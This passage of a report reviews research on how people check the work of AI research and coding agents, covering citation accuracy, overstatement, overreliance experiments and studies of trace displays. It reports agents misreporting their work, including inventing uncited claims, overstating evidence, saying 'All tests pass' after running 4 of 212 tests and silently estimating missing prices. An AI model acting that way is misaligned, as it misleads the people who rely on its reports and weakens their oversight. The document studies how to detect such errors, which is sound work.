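The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%. Perplexity's numbers are hard to reconcile, because its answers had about six citations each and more than half of those were accurate, yet almost no relevant statement had support. The judge's verdicts on factual support correlated only moderately with those of human checkers (0.62). The judge also couldn't read about 15% of the sources, mostly because of paywalls or missing pages, so it could count a statement as unsupported when only those sources supported it.

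The last column still gives a reason to be wary of source lists, because more than half of the sources that Perplexity listed were not cited in the text. These extra sources make the research look more thorough, but readers can't check them against a particular sentence.

Many citations only partly support the claim they are attached to. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that three openly available models made to real biomedical papers. A judge model rated 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as pointing to the wrong paper. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so the full papers may fully support some of the claims it rated as partly supported. The sentence about free returns would also count as partly supported, but an audit that allows only "supported" or "unsupported" would have to label it as one or the other.

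Singha Roy and colleagues measured this kind of overstatement. One model searched all of a report's cited documents for evidence supporting a conclusion, and another looked for limits and counterevidence. A judge then rated the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more meant the conclusion was materially stronger than the evidence.

Across four sets of questions, 85% to 93% of Gemini Deep Research's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 with web search and 23% to 32% for Luna. These rates are probably too high, because a human checker agreed with only 62% of the judge's ratings of 3 or more in a sample of 73 claims. The differences between systems are still large enough to matter.

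One of the overstated conclusions came from a report on how AI systems can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The report advised against permanently freezing the parts of a model that hold earlier knowledge, even though its own sources contained evidence that freezing works. A reader who opened only one supporting source would not have noticed the problem.

Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents the models had cited and had them write the reports again. This helped less than one might expect.

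| Condition | Luna: conclusions scoring 3 or more | Sonnet 5: conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Original report with web search | 29% | 61% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions to match claims to the evidence | 12% | 25% |

Even if an activity history proved that the agent had read every page, the reader would still have to compare the agent's sentences with the sources to check that they were accurate.

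The products have changed models since the 2025 audit. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine research tools on 40 tasks and scored the quality of their sources and support out of 100. ChatGPT with GPT-6 scored 86.1, Claude with Opus 5 scored 69.6, and Gemini with 3.7 Flash scored 46.1. These scores don't measure citation accuracy, so they can't show whether any product has improved since 2025, though ChatGPT ranked above Gemini in both studies. The automated judge matched human preferences about evidence in only 58.75% of 80 comparisons.

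### Citations that get lost on the way

In many research tools, some agents search and take notes, and a main agent called the orchestrator assembles the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors back through three open-source systems of this kind on 20 research tasks by comparing each agent's output with the input it had received.

In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of those were claims it had invented. The rest were citation mistakes, in which it either dropped a citation that was in its notes or relied on notes that had none. A reader who sees only the final report therefore can't tell whether the agent made up a sentence that has no citation.

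Agents that summarised one document at a time made far fewer mistakes. In AI-Q, 3.8% of excerpts copied from single pages had problems, compared with 62% of summaries that combined all the results of a search. Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and, in a separate change, replaced the researcher agents' rewritten notes with raw excerpts. These changes raised the share of claims fully supported by their citations by about 5 percentage points.

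The same excerpts would help a human reader. If the report displayed the trade magazine's sentence about "regular customers" beside the 25% claim, the owner could spot the overstatement without opening the article. The excerpt would have to be long enough to include the finding's limits, but the agent could still choose one that left out the paragraph about new customers. Researchers have tried a related idea on web agents, with summaries that cite the agent's own steps. None of the four products' help pages mentions source excerpts beside citations.

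### What a source list leaves out

Checking every citation in a report doesn't show whether the agent searched well. An agent that only searches for "benefits of free returns" can write an accurate, well-cited report and still give a shop owner bad advice.

In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the search affects what an agent reads. They used 200 questions from medical reviews, with 3,169 candidate studies that earlier reviewers had collected. Each study had a score from −1 to 1 for which side of the question it supported and how strongly. Two small open models searched the same studies once with the supporting evidence first and once with the opposing evidence first. The average score of the studies they read differed by 0.24 between the two orders.

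The same evidence was available in both cases, so accurate citations could have led to different conclusions. Xiao and colleagues developed a correction that reduced the difference by 39%. It needs a fixed collection of documents and a record of how likely the agent was to choose each one, which a person using ChatGPT on the open web doesn't have. The experiment used small models on medical studies, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in commercial products.

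The audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found a similar problem in finished answers. On debated questions, 54.7% of ChatGPT's deep-research answers and 80.1% of Gemini's did not include arguments from both sides. Readers can't tell from a source list whether the agent never searched for the other side or found it and left it out.

*Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) noted that Google's tool reviewed many relevant resources but often didn't mention them in its reports. There may be good reasons for this, such as several pages repeating one fact, but a reader can't judge that without a full list of the pages the tool opened.

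Pages that failed to load are even harder to notice. *How Deep Research Works* (Sridhar and Selvan, 2025), a talk by two of the people behind Gemini Deep Research, lists surviving failures as one requirement for a research agent. This is sensible because one broken page shouldn't end a ten-minute run. But if the best study of free returns was behind a paywall, the agent may carry on with weaker sources and produce a report that looks just as complete. The final report would need a line such as "I could not open three of the pages I found", which would take almost no space.

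An activity history could show some of these gaps if it recorded every search term, opened page and failed request. OpenAI doesn't say whether ChatGPT's history is that detailed. Drawing a long run as a tree might make abandoned lines of research easier to find, but it could not show searches the agent never made.

### The cost of checking

The shop owner might need two minutes to check the sentence about free returns by opening the link, finding the 25% and reading the surrounding paragraphs. That is reasonable for a sentence on which a decision depends, but checking a whole report this way would take too long. In the 2025 audit, ChatGPT's research answers averaged about 142 statements with 1.4 citations each, or roughly 200 citations per answer. At two minutes each, checking them all would take more than six hours.

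Overstatement takes more work to rule out than a wrong number, because the evidence against a claim may be in a different source from the one cited. QUEST, an open research agent that Singha Roy and colleagues tested, drew on about 10 documents per report, totaling 40,000 to 55,000 words. Reading them takes around three hours at 250 words a minute, and QUEST had some of the smallest source collections in the study. Google says Gemini can process hundreds of pages in one session.

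Checking whether the search was complete has no such upper limit, because the owner would have to repeat the research and still couldn't be sure that the second search had found everything. A partial check takes much less time. The owner can spend five minutes reading the search terms in the activity history, if there is one, and then run a search with the opposite slant, such as "free returns losses small shops". Finding nothing would prove little, but a good study that the report doesn't mention would be a strong reason to distrust its conclusion, whether the agent had missed the study or left it out.

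## Why people skip checking: experiments and interviews on verification cost

Few people will spend six hours checking the citations in one report, but people also skip checks that take a minute. Researchers have often blamed mental habits, such as fixing on the first answer or trusting an AI system more just because it offers an explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that skipping a check is closer to a choice. People weigh the effort against what they stand to gain from a right answer, often without being aware of it, and accept the AI's answer when the check doesn't seem worthwhile.

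This account fits some everyday behaviour. People rarely use an auto-suggested reply for an important email to their boss, because a bad reply could have serious consequences and reading the suggestion takes seconds. The account could also explain why many experiments had found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance. If an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and lists them ingredient by ingredient to justify the total, checking the list takes about as much effort as making a fresh estimate, so the explanation saves the person no work and gives them no new reason to check.

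### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes, because they could make the task harder by making the maze bigger. Participants recruited online had to say which of four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the AI's route to it drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route crossed a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake.

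Across five studies with 731 participants, they varied the effort and the reward.

| What they varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested exit alone, or with the route drawn | 340 | The route reduced overreliance in 50×50 mazes, with no clear difference in 10×10 or 25×25 mazes |
| Route drawn, or written out as "left, up, right" and so on | 340, half of them from the first study | More overreliance with the written route |
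| Ways of making the mistake more obvious | 286, of whom 31 were new | No overreliance when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
| Bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 for each correct maze | 114 | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| More pay without the route, or less pay with it | 76 | People gave up more pay for the route in harder mazes, and more for a drawn route than a written one |

In a small maze, people can find the exit almost as quickly as they can follow the AI's line. In a 50×50 maze, following the line is much faster than finding the exit, and the drawn route reduced overreliance only in mazes of this size. This result held up with new participants in the bonus study. The medium mazes fit the account less well, because Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that the route would help there too, and it didn't. They suggest that those mazes weren't hard enough, which may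 be right, but they offered this explanation only after seeing the result.

The written routes contained every step of the drawn route, yet people who received them accepted wrong exits about as often as people who received no explanation. The route drawn as a blue line took almost no work to check, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. A full agent trace has the same drawback as the written routes. It contains all the information, but the reader has to work through it step by step and compare it with something else, such as the diff or the closing report.

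A harness can rarely mark an agent's mistake so clearly, because it has no equivalent of the maze program's data on where the walls were to show which step was wrong. But software can easily detect some mismatches. For example, a harness could print "4 of 212 tests run" beside "All tests pass" without analyzing the code.

The maze task was also easier on participants than most real work. Little depended on the answer, some participants found the task fun, and any error was visible in the route.

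### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations that made checking hardly any easier. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as a person working alone. Everyone with the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which in the review task highlighted the words or sentences that supported the AI's verdict.

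People with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations didn't measurably improve their results. On the beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time with just the confidence score and 88% when highlights were added. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

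On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on those reviews were obvious enough to make people wary of it.

Highlights are a poor way to check an AI's verdict on a review because the AI can have sensible reasons and still be wrong. A film review might praise the special effects in its first sentence and call the film terrible in its last. To rule that out, someone who sees only the highlighted praise has to read the whole review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

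The same pattern appeared with language models. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional model answered each question and was right half the time.

| What came with the model's answer | Agreement when it was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
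| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to three sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high from the start because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as in the earlier experiment. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which is what a display for checking should do. But when people got both an explanation and sources, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they got neither. This matters for coding agents because they nearly always present their evidence with a fluent closing report.

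Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. Only three explanations did, so other differences between the questions may have contributed. The shop owner's "All tests pass" and "208 deselected" contradict each other in the same way.

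### What makes an explanation checkable

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, which would explain both the maze and the review results. They sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation made this possible. In the five where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not outperform both, and in the remaining three they did so even without the explanation. Because Fok and Weld sorted the tasks after the results were known, the split is weaker evidence than it looks.

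They compare the drawn route to a solved puzzle, which is much quicker to check than to solve. However, if the route crosses a wall, the reader learns that the route is wrong but not whether the exit is. The shop owner's test output has the same limit. The owner can tell from "4 passed, 208 deselected" that the agent had no basis for saying that all tests pass, but has to run the other 208 tests to find out whether the code is fine.

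People also need some knowledge of the task to verify an answer. Anyone can see a line cross a wall, but only someone who knows that the current settings are somewhere else can tell that `backup/import.yaml` is the wrong file. A row that names the file can therefore take the project's owner three seconds to check and be useless to a contractor who joined that morning.

Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, it matters less whether an explanation reflects how the AI really reached its answer than whether a person can check it. If so, a user who only wants to know whether the work is right loses more when a product hides test output than when it hides the model's reasoning. Reasoning can still help if it contains something to test, such as the assumption about UTC.

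*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It proposes a measure of how well a model's justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, and finds that improving on this measure requires outside information suited to the subject. In a coding run, tool results are the obvious source of that information.

### Hiding the answer or hiding the evidence

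A designer can make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, instead of making the answer easier to check. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In three other versions, participants had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

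These delays helped when the AI was wrong. The share of people who picked the AI's wrong ingredient fell from 64% to 48%, and the share who picked the right one rose from 8% to 27%. That was still well below the 49% people achieved on the same questions without AI. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, the delays made no significant difference to how often people found the right ingredient.

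Participants found the versions with delays more complex. When the AI was wrong, they also tended to do worse with the versions they liked and trusted more. A company that chose its display by user preference could therefore end up with more overreliance.

One of these versions put the answer behind a click. Coding agents mostly show the closing report in full and put the evidence behind a click. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation, and a coding product could similarly put the last test output above the agent's report.

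Having to click can deter many people from checking sources. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Participants answered correctly 60.1% of the time when they had opened a source and 49.2% when they hadn't, but opening sources increased the time per question from 1.08 to 2.11 minutes. When the model was wrong, participants who had opened a source still answered only 37% of questions correctly. More careful participants may have been more likely to click, so the sources might have helped less than these figures suggest.

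But Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found that people will open folded evidence under some conditions. They gave 208 participants eight claims, each with a language model's verdict and two documents folded into boxes on the same screen. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. When the model explained its verdict, 55% to 57% opened everything, compared with 83% when it didn't. Participants seem to have read the explanations in place of some of the documents, although the explanations didn't make them more likely to accept a wrong verdict.

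The two studies differ in several ways, so the location of the evidence can't explain the whole gap. Warren and colleagues designed the task to make people evaluate the AI, and gave them up to five minutes per claim. But their boxes also had advantages that most collapsed tool calls lack. There were only two boxes, participants knew what was inside, and the text opened beside the claim. A row labeled "Explored 6 tools" doesn't show which call is worth opening, and Claude Code's Ctrl+O takes the user to another screen.

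Having easy access to checking tools doesn't lead everyone to use them. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some participants with high trust in chatbots accepted answers unchecked even though they had fact-checking tools. Others looked at further sources but judged them against the chatbot's answer because they had seen it first.

### When a check pays

The cost-benefit account can be written as a simple rule. A check pays if

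chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a run has a 10% chance of containing an error, and the shop owner later loses 60 minutes to each error nobody catches. An owner who accepts every run unchecked then loses an average of 6 minutes per run.

| Check | Cost | Errors found | Average time saved | Net result |
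|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole trace | 10 minutes | 80% | 4.8 minutes | Loses 5.2 minutes |
| Open three rows | 1 minute | 50% | 3 minutes | Gains 2 minutes |
| Look for the same rows inside a collapsed group | 3 minutes | 20% | 1.2 minutes | Loses 1.8 minutes |
| Read "4 of 212 tests run" beside the report | 0.1 minutes | 20% | 1.2 minutes | Gains 1.1 minutes |

Reading the trace finds the most errors, but it saves the owner only 4.8 minutes (0.10 × 0.80 × 60), less than half the time it takes. Opening three rows misses half the errors but saves three times as much time as it takes.

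Collapsing the rows makes checking take more effort, because the owner has to open the group and search it. It also lowers the chance of finding the error, because the owner can't see which rows look odd and may give up before reaching the right one. In the example, these two changes mean the check is no longer worth doing, so an owner who stops checking after such an update is responding sensibly to the display.

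Collapsing rows can also make checks faster. In a run with 200 calls, the three useful rows may be lost among dozens of routine ones, and folding the routine ones makes the useful ones easier to find. How much this helps depends on which rows the product folds and what the summary line keeps. The last check in the table takes six seconds because the product has already extracted the one detail that matters.

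Higher stakes justify more reading, but the threshold for reading the whole trace is high. With the other numbers unchanged, reading it all is better than not checking once an error wastes more than 125 minutes. Opening three rows is still better until an error wastes 300 minutes, because reading the rest takes another 9 minutes and finds only another 30% of the errors. A fault that mixes up a week of orders could easily waste that much time, but a misaligned button wouldn't.

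The rule also explains why btown, the chief technology officer who looked at the first file names in each Claude Code run, cared so much about losing them. If a wrong turn wastes an hour, a three-second check needs to catch only one in every 1,200 runs to save as much time as it takes. btown reported seeing a wrong turn at least once a day.

Boris Cherny's argument that Claude Code can show less as models improve also fits the rule. If the chance of an error falls from 10% to 3%, opening three rows saves only 0.9 minutes on average, less than the check takes. If longer runs also double the loss to 120 minutes, it saves 1.8 minutes and is worthwhile again. As errors become rarer, a display has to make checks quicker to keep them worthwhile, unless the remaining errors waste more time.

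In practice, nobody knows these numbers, and people can misjudge them from experience. If 10% of runs contain an error and a check catches half of those errors, 19 out of 20 checks find nothing. About 60% of people would find nothing in their first ten checks and might reasonably conclude that checking is pointless, even though it saves them time on average.

The person who skips the check may not be the one harmed by the error. A developer who saves a minute may lose a colleague an afternoon or send a customer the wrong order. The rule gives the right answer for a team only if the loss includes everyone's time.

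If the rule is right, some overreliance is worth accepting. Fok and Weld distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. An owner who skips the ten-minute read will sometimes accept a faulty run, even though skipping the read was the right choice given what they knew.

### How developers check in practice

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them daily. The developers rarely watched a run as it happened, and most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning. They put more effort into planning with the agent beforehand and reviewing the result afterwards.

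Dhanorkar and colleagues think that the size of the tasks is a main reason. These developers split their work into small pieces that an agent could finish quickly, so they lost little by waiting for the result. One had also found that correcting an agent halfway didn't get it back on track, so this developer would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. That makes watching less valuable than it was for the Claude Code users who interrupted runs to add a little context. When the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study did notice trouble during a run, they often noticed it through indirect signs, such as an unusually long running time. Cursor's "Worked for 2m 33s" line shows the running time but hides nearly everything else.

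Reviewing the result was expensive too. Several found an agent's code slower to understand than their own, and one pointed out that every request for a fix meant reviewing the code again. They had developed four shortcuts to keep the cost down:

- They judged the work by the agent's plan. One developer read the plan and the result, and said of the steps between them, "I don't care what it does in between."
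- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, because test results are quicker to read than code.
- They skimmed method names, summaries and the agent's stated reasons for anything that looked out of place.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know, such as an unfamiliar library.

Most of these checks would have missed the mistake in the shop owner's run. A plan to fix the date parsing would probably read the same whichever settings file the agent then opened, and all four tests passed. An owner who skimmed the steps might have noticed the word `backup` if the display showed whole paths. An owner who knew little about time zones would have trusted the agent about UTC.

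These shortcuts are reasonable, and some of the developers knew the limits of these shortcuts. Several noted that relying on test results works only if the tests are good. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. That check takes little effort, but both agents could make the same assumption about UTC.

One developer read and approved every line of code for part of a larger system, where colleagues' decisions depended on someone knowing exactly how the code behaved. Other developers let agents run freely on prototypes they only wanted to demonstrate. Both habits fit the cost-benefit account, since an error in the larger system would do far more harm than one in a prototype.

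Seventeen interviews can show that these shortcuts exist, but not how common they are. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most of the 17 worked for well-funded firms that gave them generous access to AI. They were describing their own habits, which people don't always do accurately. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the developers were delegating small tasks. Someone whose agent now works for hours has more to lose from an early mistake but also much more to watch, so they might check more or less than these developers did.

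Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, observed developers at work instead of interviewing them. Four engineers at a software company in the Philippines used the coding agent Cline to write a script that would find the Excel file containing a certain sheet, copy some of its columns and create a new workbook. The engineers' experience ranged from under a year to more than ten years.

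All four participants concentrated while planning, and most reread the conversation before letting the agent start. Their attention dropped once it began to write and run code. Two looked away from the laptop until it produced a result or asked a question, and the study's title quotes another. Afterwards, without access to the code, none could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first function did.

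An engineer can know that a script works without knowing how many functions it has, so it would be unfair to treat the function count as a failed check. These engineers did check the Excel file that the task asked for. One found inconsistencies in it and gave the agent clearer instructions until they were gone. Catalan and colleagues describe a pattern in which people start with the easiest check that could confirm success and look deeper only if it fails. That is probably good enough for a script that someone runs once, but it works less well when a wrong result looks plausible, such as when the importer dates a 3 May order as 5 March.

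The study didn't include planted errors, so it can't show whether the engineers would have missed any. It involved only four people from one company and a single short task, so it is best read as a description of how attention fades during a run. Catalan and colleagues call it formative and plan a larger study with eye tracking.

Colleagues may influence these habits as much as the display does. The developer who ignored the steps between plan and result added, "That's what everyone does." *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates this effect and finds that people check less when they can see others using unchecked answers. Making checks easier didn't reduce the harm from overreliance on its own, because the social influence remained, but letting people see each other's checks did. This is a prediction from a model, not an observation of real teams. A team could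 easily test it by having reviewers write what they checked on each pull request, for example "ran all 212 tests, didn't read the log".

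## Magentic-UI: three user studies of how a trace is presented

An agent run with dozens of steps is much harder to check than a maze with a line drawn through it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check real traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

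Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that operates a web browser and can also run code and handle files. It proposes a plan, which the user can edit, then carries it out. One half of the screen describes the agent's actions in text, and the other shows the live browser or earlier screenshots. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot.

In Magentic-UI (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), each step of the plan is a banner that contains the agent's actions. The banner collapses when the agent finishes the step, to avoid overwhelming the user. Claude Code and Cursor collapse finished work for the same reason, but Magentic-UI replaces it with a written summary rather than a count or a duration.

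### A plausible price for the aquarium

In the first study, participants used this interface unmodified. Each gave the agent three tasks at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, so the results measure what the participant and agent achieved together.

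| Task | Right | Different but acceptable | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 8 | – | 1 |
| Recipes | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Aquarium passes | 2 | – | 10 |

Another 11 attempts ran out of time or hit technical faults. The agent produced most of the wrong recipe lists because it never scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, although the heading was visible.

The aquarium family had two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and planned four visits. The Seattle Aquarium admits children aged three and under free, so the calculation is

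saving = 4 × (2 × adult price + youth price) − price of the annual pass.

The most common mistake, in six attempts, was that the agent estimated the youth price when it couldn't find it. If its guess was $5 too low, the saving came out $20 too low, but the arithmetic was still right and the answer looked plausible. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them reached the right answer.

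The question was also imprecise. Seattle Aquarium ticket prices vary by date, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation: the average price, the highest price, or weekend prices only. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Two participants found out, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else, so the count of ten wrong out of twelve is lenient.

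Participants missed the estimated price partly because of where they looked. Four mainly reviewed the final result, and four others looked further only if something in it seemed wrong. The saving looked plausible, so they had no reason to look further. Nine complained that the text, screenshots or plans were too long, repetitive or hard to relate to distinct steps. One said it was hard to go back after missing the moment something happened, and people missed many such moments with three tasks running.

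Participants who noticed a problem didn't always act on it. One saw that the agent was taking prices from somewhere other than the aquarium's own website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

In the only wrong pizza order, the log recorded three items going into the cart, but the browser had added only two. The participant read the log and believed it. More text wouldn't have prevented this error, but a screenshot of the cart would have shown that an item was missing.

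Participants still liked the interface. Mozannar and colleagues apparently describe the same sessions, and they report a score of 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Of the 12 participants, 11 did not find the system unnecessarily complex.

### A flowchart, a cited summary and a checklist

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays and made them by hand from real runs. Twelve employees took part, eight of whom had been in the first study. They imagined coming back to a finished task, looked at the agent's answer, and decided whether it was right, wrong or impossible to confirm. The designs were:

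- Flowchart, with a box for each important action and arrows between them.
- Citation, a short written justification of the answer with an overview of the process. Clicking an underlined phrase opened the supporting screenshots.
- Specification, a list of requirements that the answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. For a Friday train ticket, one requirement would be that the search covered Fridays. For a museum membership, an assumption might be that the family wanted no guest passes.

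All three designs linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted, and the full trace was still available beside them.

A Specification display for the shop owner's run might look like this:

```
Requirements
[x] The importer reads the suppliers' dates
[x] All tests pass
Assumptions
 -  Suppliers write the month first (backup/import.yaml)
 -  Timestamps without a time zone are in UTC
```

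The owner could spot the outdated settings file and the UTC mistake in a few seconds without opening anything. But the test claim has a tick beside it, which is worse than no information.

| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Mean time on wrong answers | Mean time on right answers | Mean preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s | 5 min 20 s | 2.75 |
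| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s | 9 min 34 s | 2.17 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s | 8 min 12 s | 2.08 |

The first column doesn't establish a clear ranking, because its percentages correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. Each design also had its own three questions, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so Specification may have had mistakes that were easier to spot. "Insufficient information" counted as a correct response to both of Citation's wrong answers, but to only one of the two for each of the other designs. A single question could also greatly affect the times. Citation was the fastest design for wrong answers and the slowest for right ones, probably because its only question with a right answer took a long time to check.

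Specification was slow regardless of the answer. Participants spent almost nine minutes on each of its questions, although they had estimated that doing the task themselves would take about seven. Thinking aloud and typing out their reasons added time, and the scale for their estimates stopped at "10+". Still, few people will check an agent's work if checking takes as long as doing the task themselves.

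Part of the delay came from going back to the full trace, which participants did eight times with Specification, four times with Flowchart and twice with Citation. One said the context was "very torn apart". Readers can't tell from a requirement alone when the agent dealt with it or what it did next. Another participant valued Specification because it was the only design that showed what the agent had failed to find. The other two designs made the agent's results look more certain than they were.

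Every design, and the original trace, was one participant's favorite and another's least favorite. The original trace had the worst mean preference rank, 3.00. But when eight participants ranked the displays by how well they would support checking, the original trace came first, at 2.00, because it had the most detail.

For the three new designs, the ones people preferred were roughly the ones that helped them find errors, but this isn't always so. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people compared six layouts of a model's reasoning about arithmetic, factual and logic problems. They preferred layouts with an explicit plan or a list of sub-problems, but were better at finding errors the researchers had inserted when the reasoning was shown as plain steps. The preferred layouts also led to more false alarms. These traces averaged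 about four steps, so the result doesn't support showing people a plain list of 200 steps.

### Why a reasonable process reassures people

Six of the 12 participants in the design comparison justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's process made sense. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". This is probably the most important finding of the three studies, because many agent displays offer a summary of the process.

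A flowchart of the shop owner's run would have boxes for finding the date format, changing the parser and running the tests, the same steps a competent developer would take in the same order. It would not show that the agent read the wrong copy of the settings and ran only 4 tests. A display that shortens a run to its main steps tends to keep the sensible plan and omit the mistakes made in carrying it out, so the reader ends up approving the plan without seeing those mistakes.

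People can still spot an error from the process if a step is missing. In one task, the agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children recommended, and one participant noticed that it had never checked whether the reviewers had children. Flowcharts are good for showing that a step is missing, but much less useful when the agent took the right step and did it badly.

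Supporting evidence reassured people too, even when they hadn't examined all of it. Four participants cited the evidence on the screen to justify accepting a wrong answer, and five didn't open every screenshot when several supported the same point.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested a related problem with people who had no means of checking the answer. High-school graduates judged a model's answers to hard science and maths questions, half of which were wrong. There were 25 participants for each type of explanation. Their reported accuracy implies these acceptance rates:

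| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The differences in acceptance of wrong answers are small for groups of this size. The full reasoning mostly raised acceptance of right answers, so it did less harm than the paper's warnings about false trust suggest. But only the version with arguments on both sides lowered acceptance of wrong answers. A list of assumptions may help in a similar way, since each assumption shows readers another way the agent could have done the task.

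### The checklist linked to the trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built their final interface around Specification and tried to add the context it lacked. Each requirement got a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. When users clicked a requirement or assumption, the interface scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted them. The screenshots linked to the live websites.

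Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with an ordinary Magentic-UI trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the tasks across the two interfaces, so this comparison is fairer than the earlier one between the three designs. Participants had about five minutes per run, could use the browser freely, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

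Effect sizes are given as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. For example, people who correctly found an error took 41 seconds less on average with the new interface. The typical spread of the times was about 62 seconds, so g is −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the 95% interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

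| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval | Includes zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 | Yes |
| Time, all judgements | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 | Yes |
| Time when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 | Yes |
| Confidence, all judgements | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 | Yes |
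| Confidence when people found an error | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 | −0.41 to 1.23 | Yes |
| Confidence when people accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 | Yes |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 | No |

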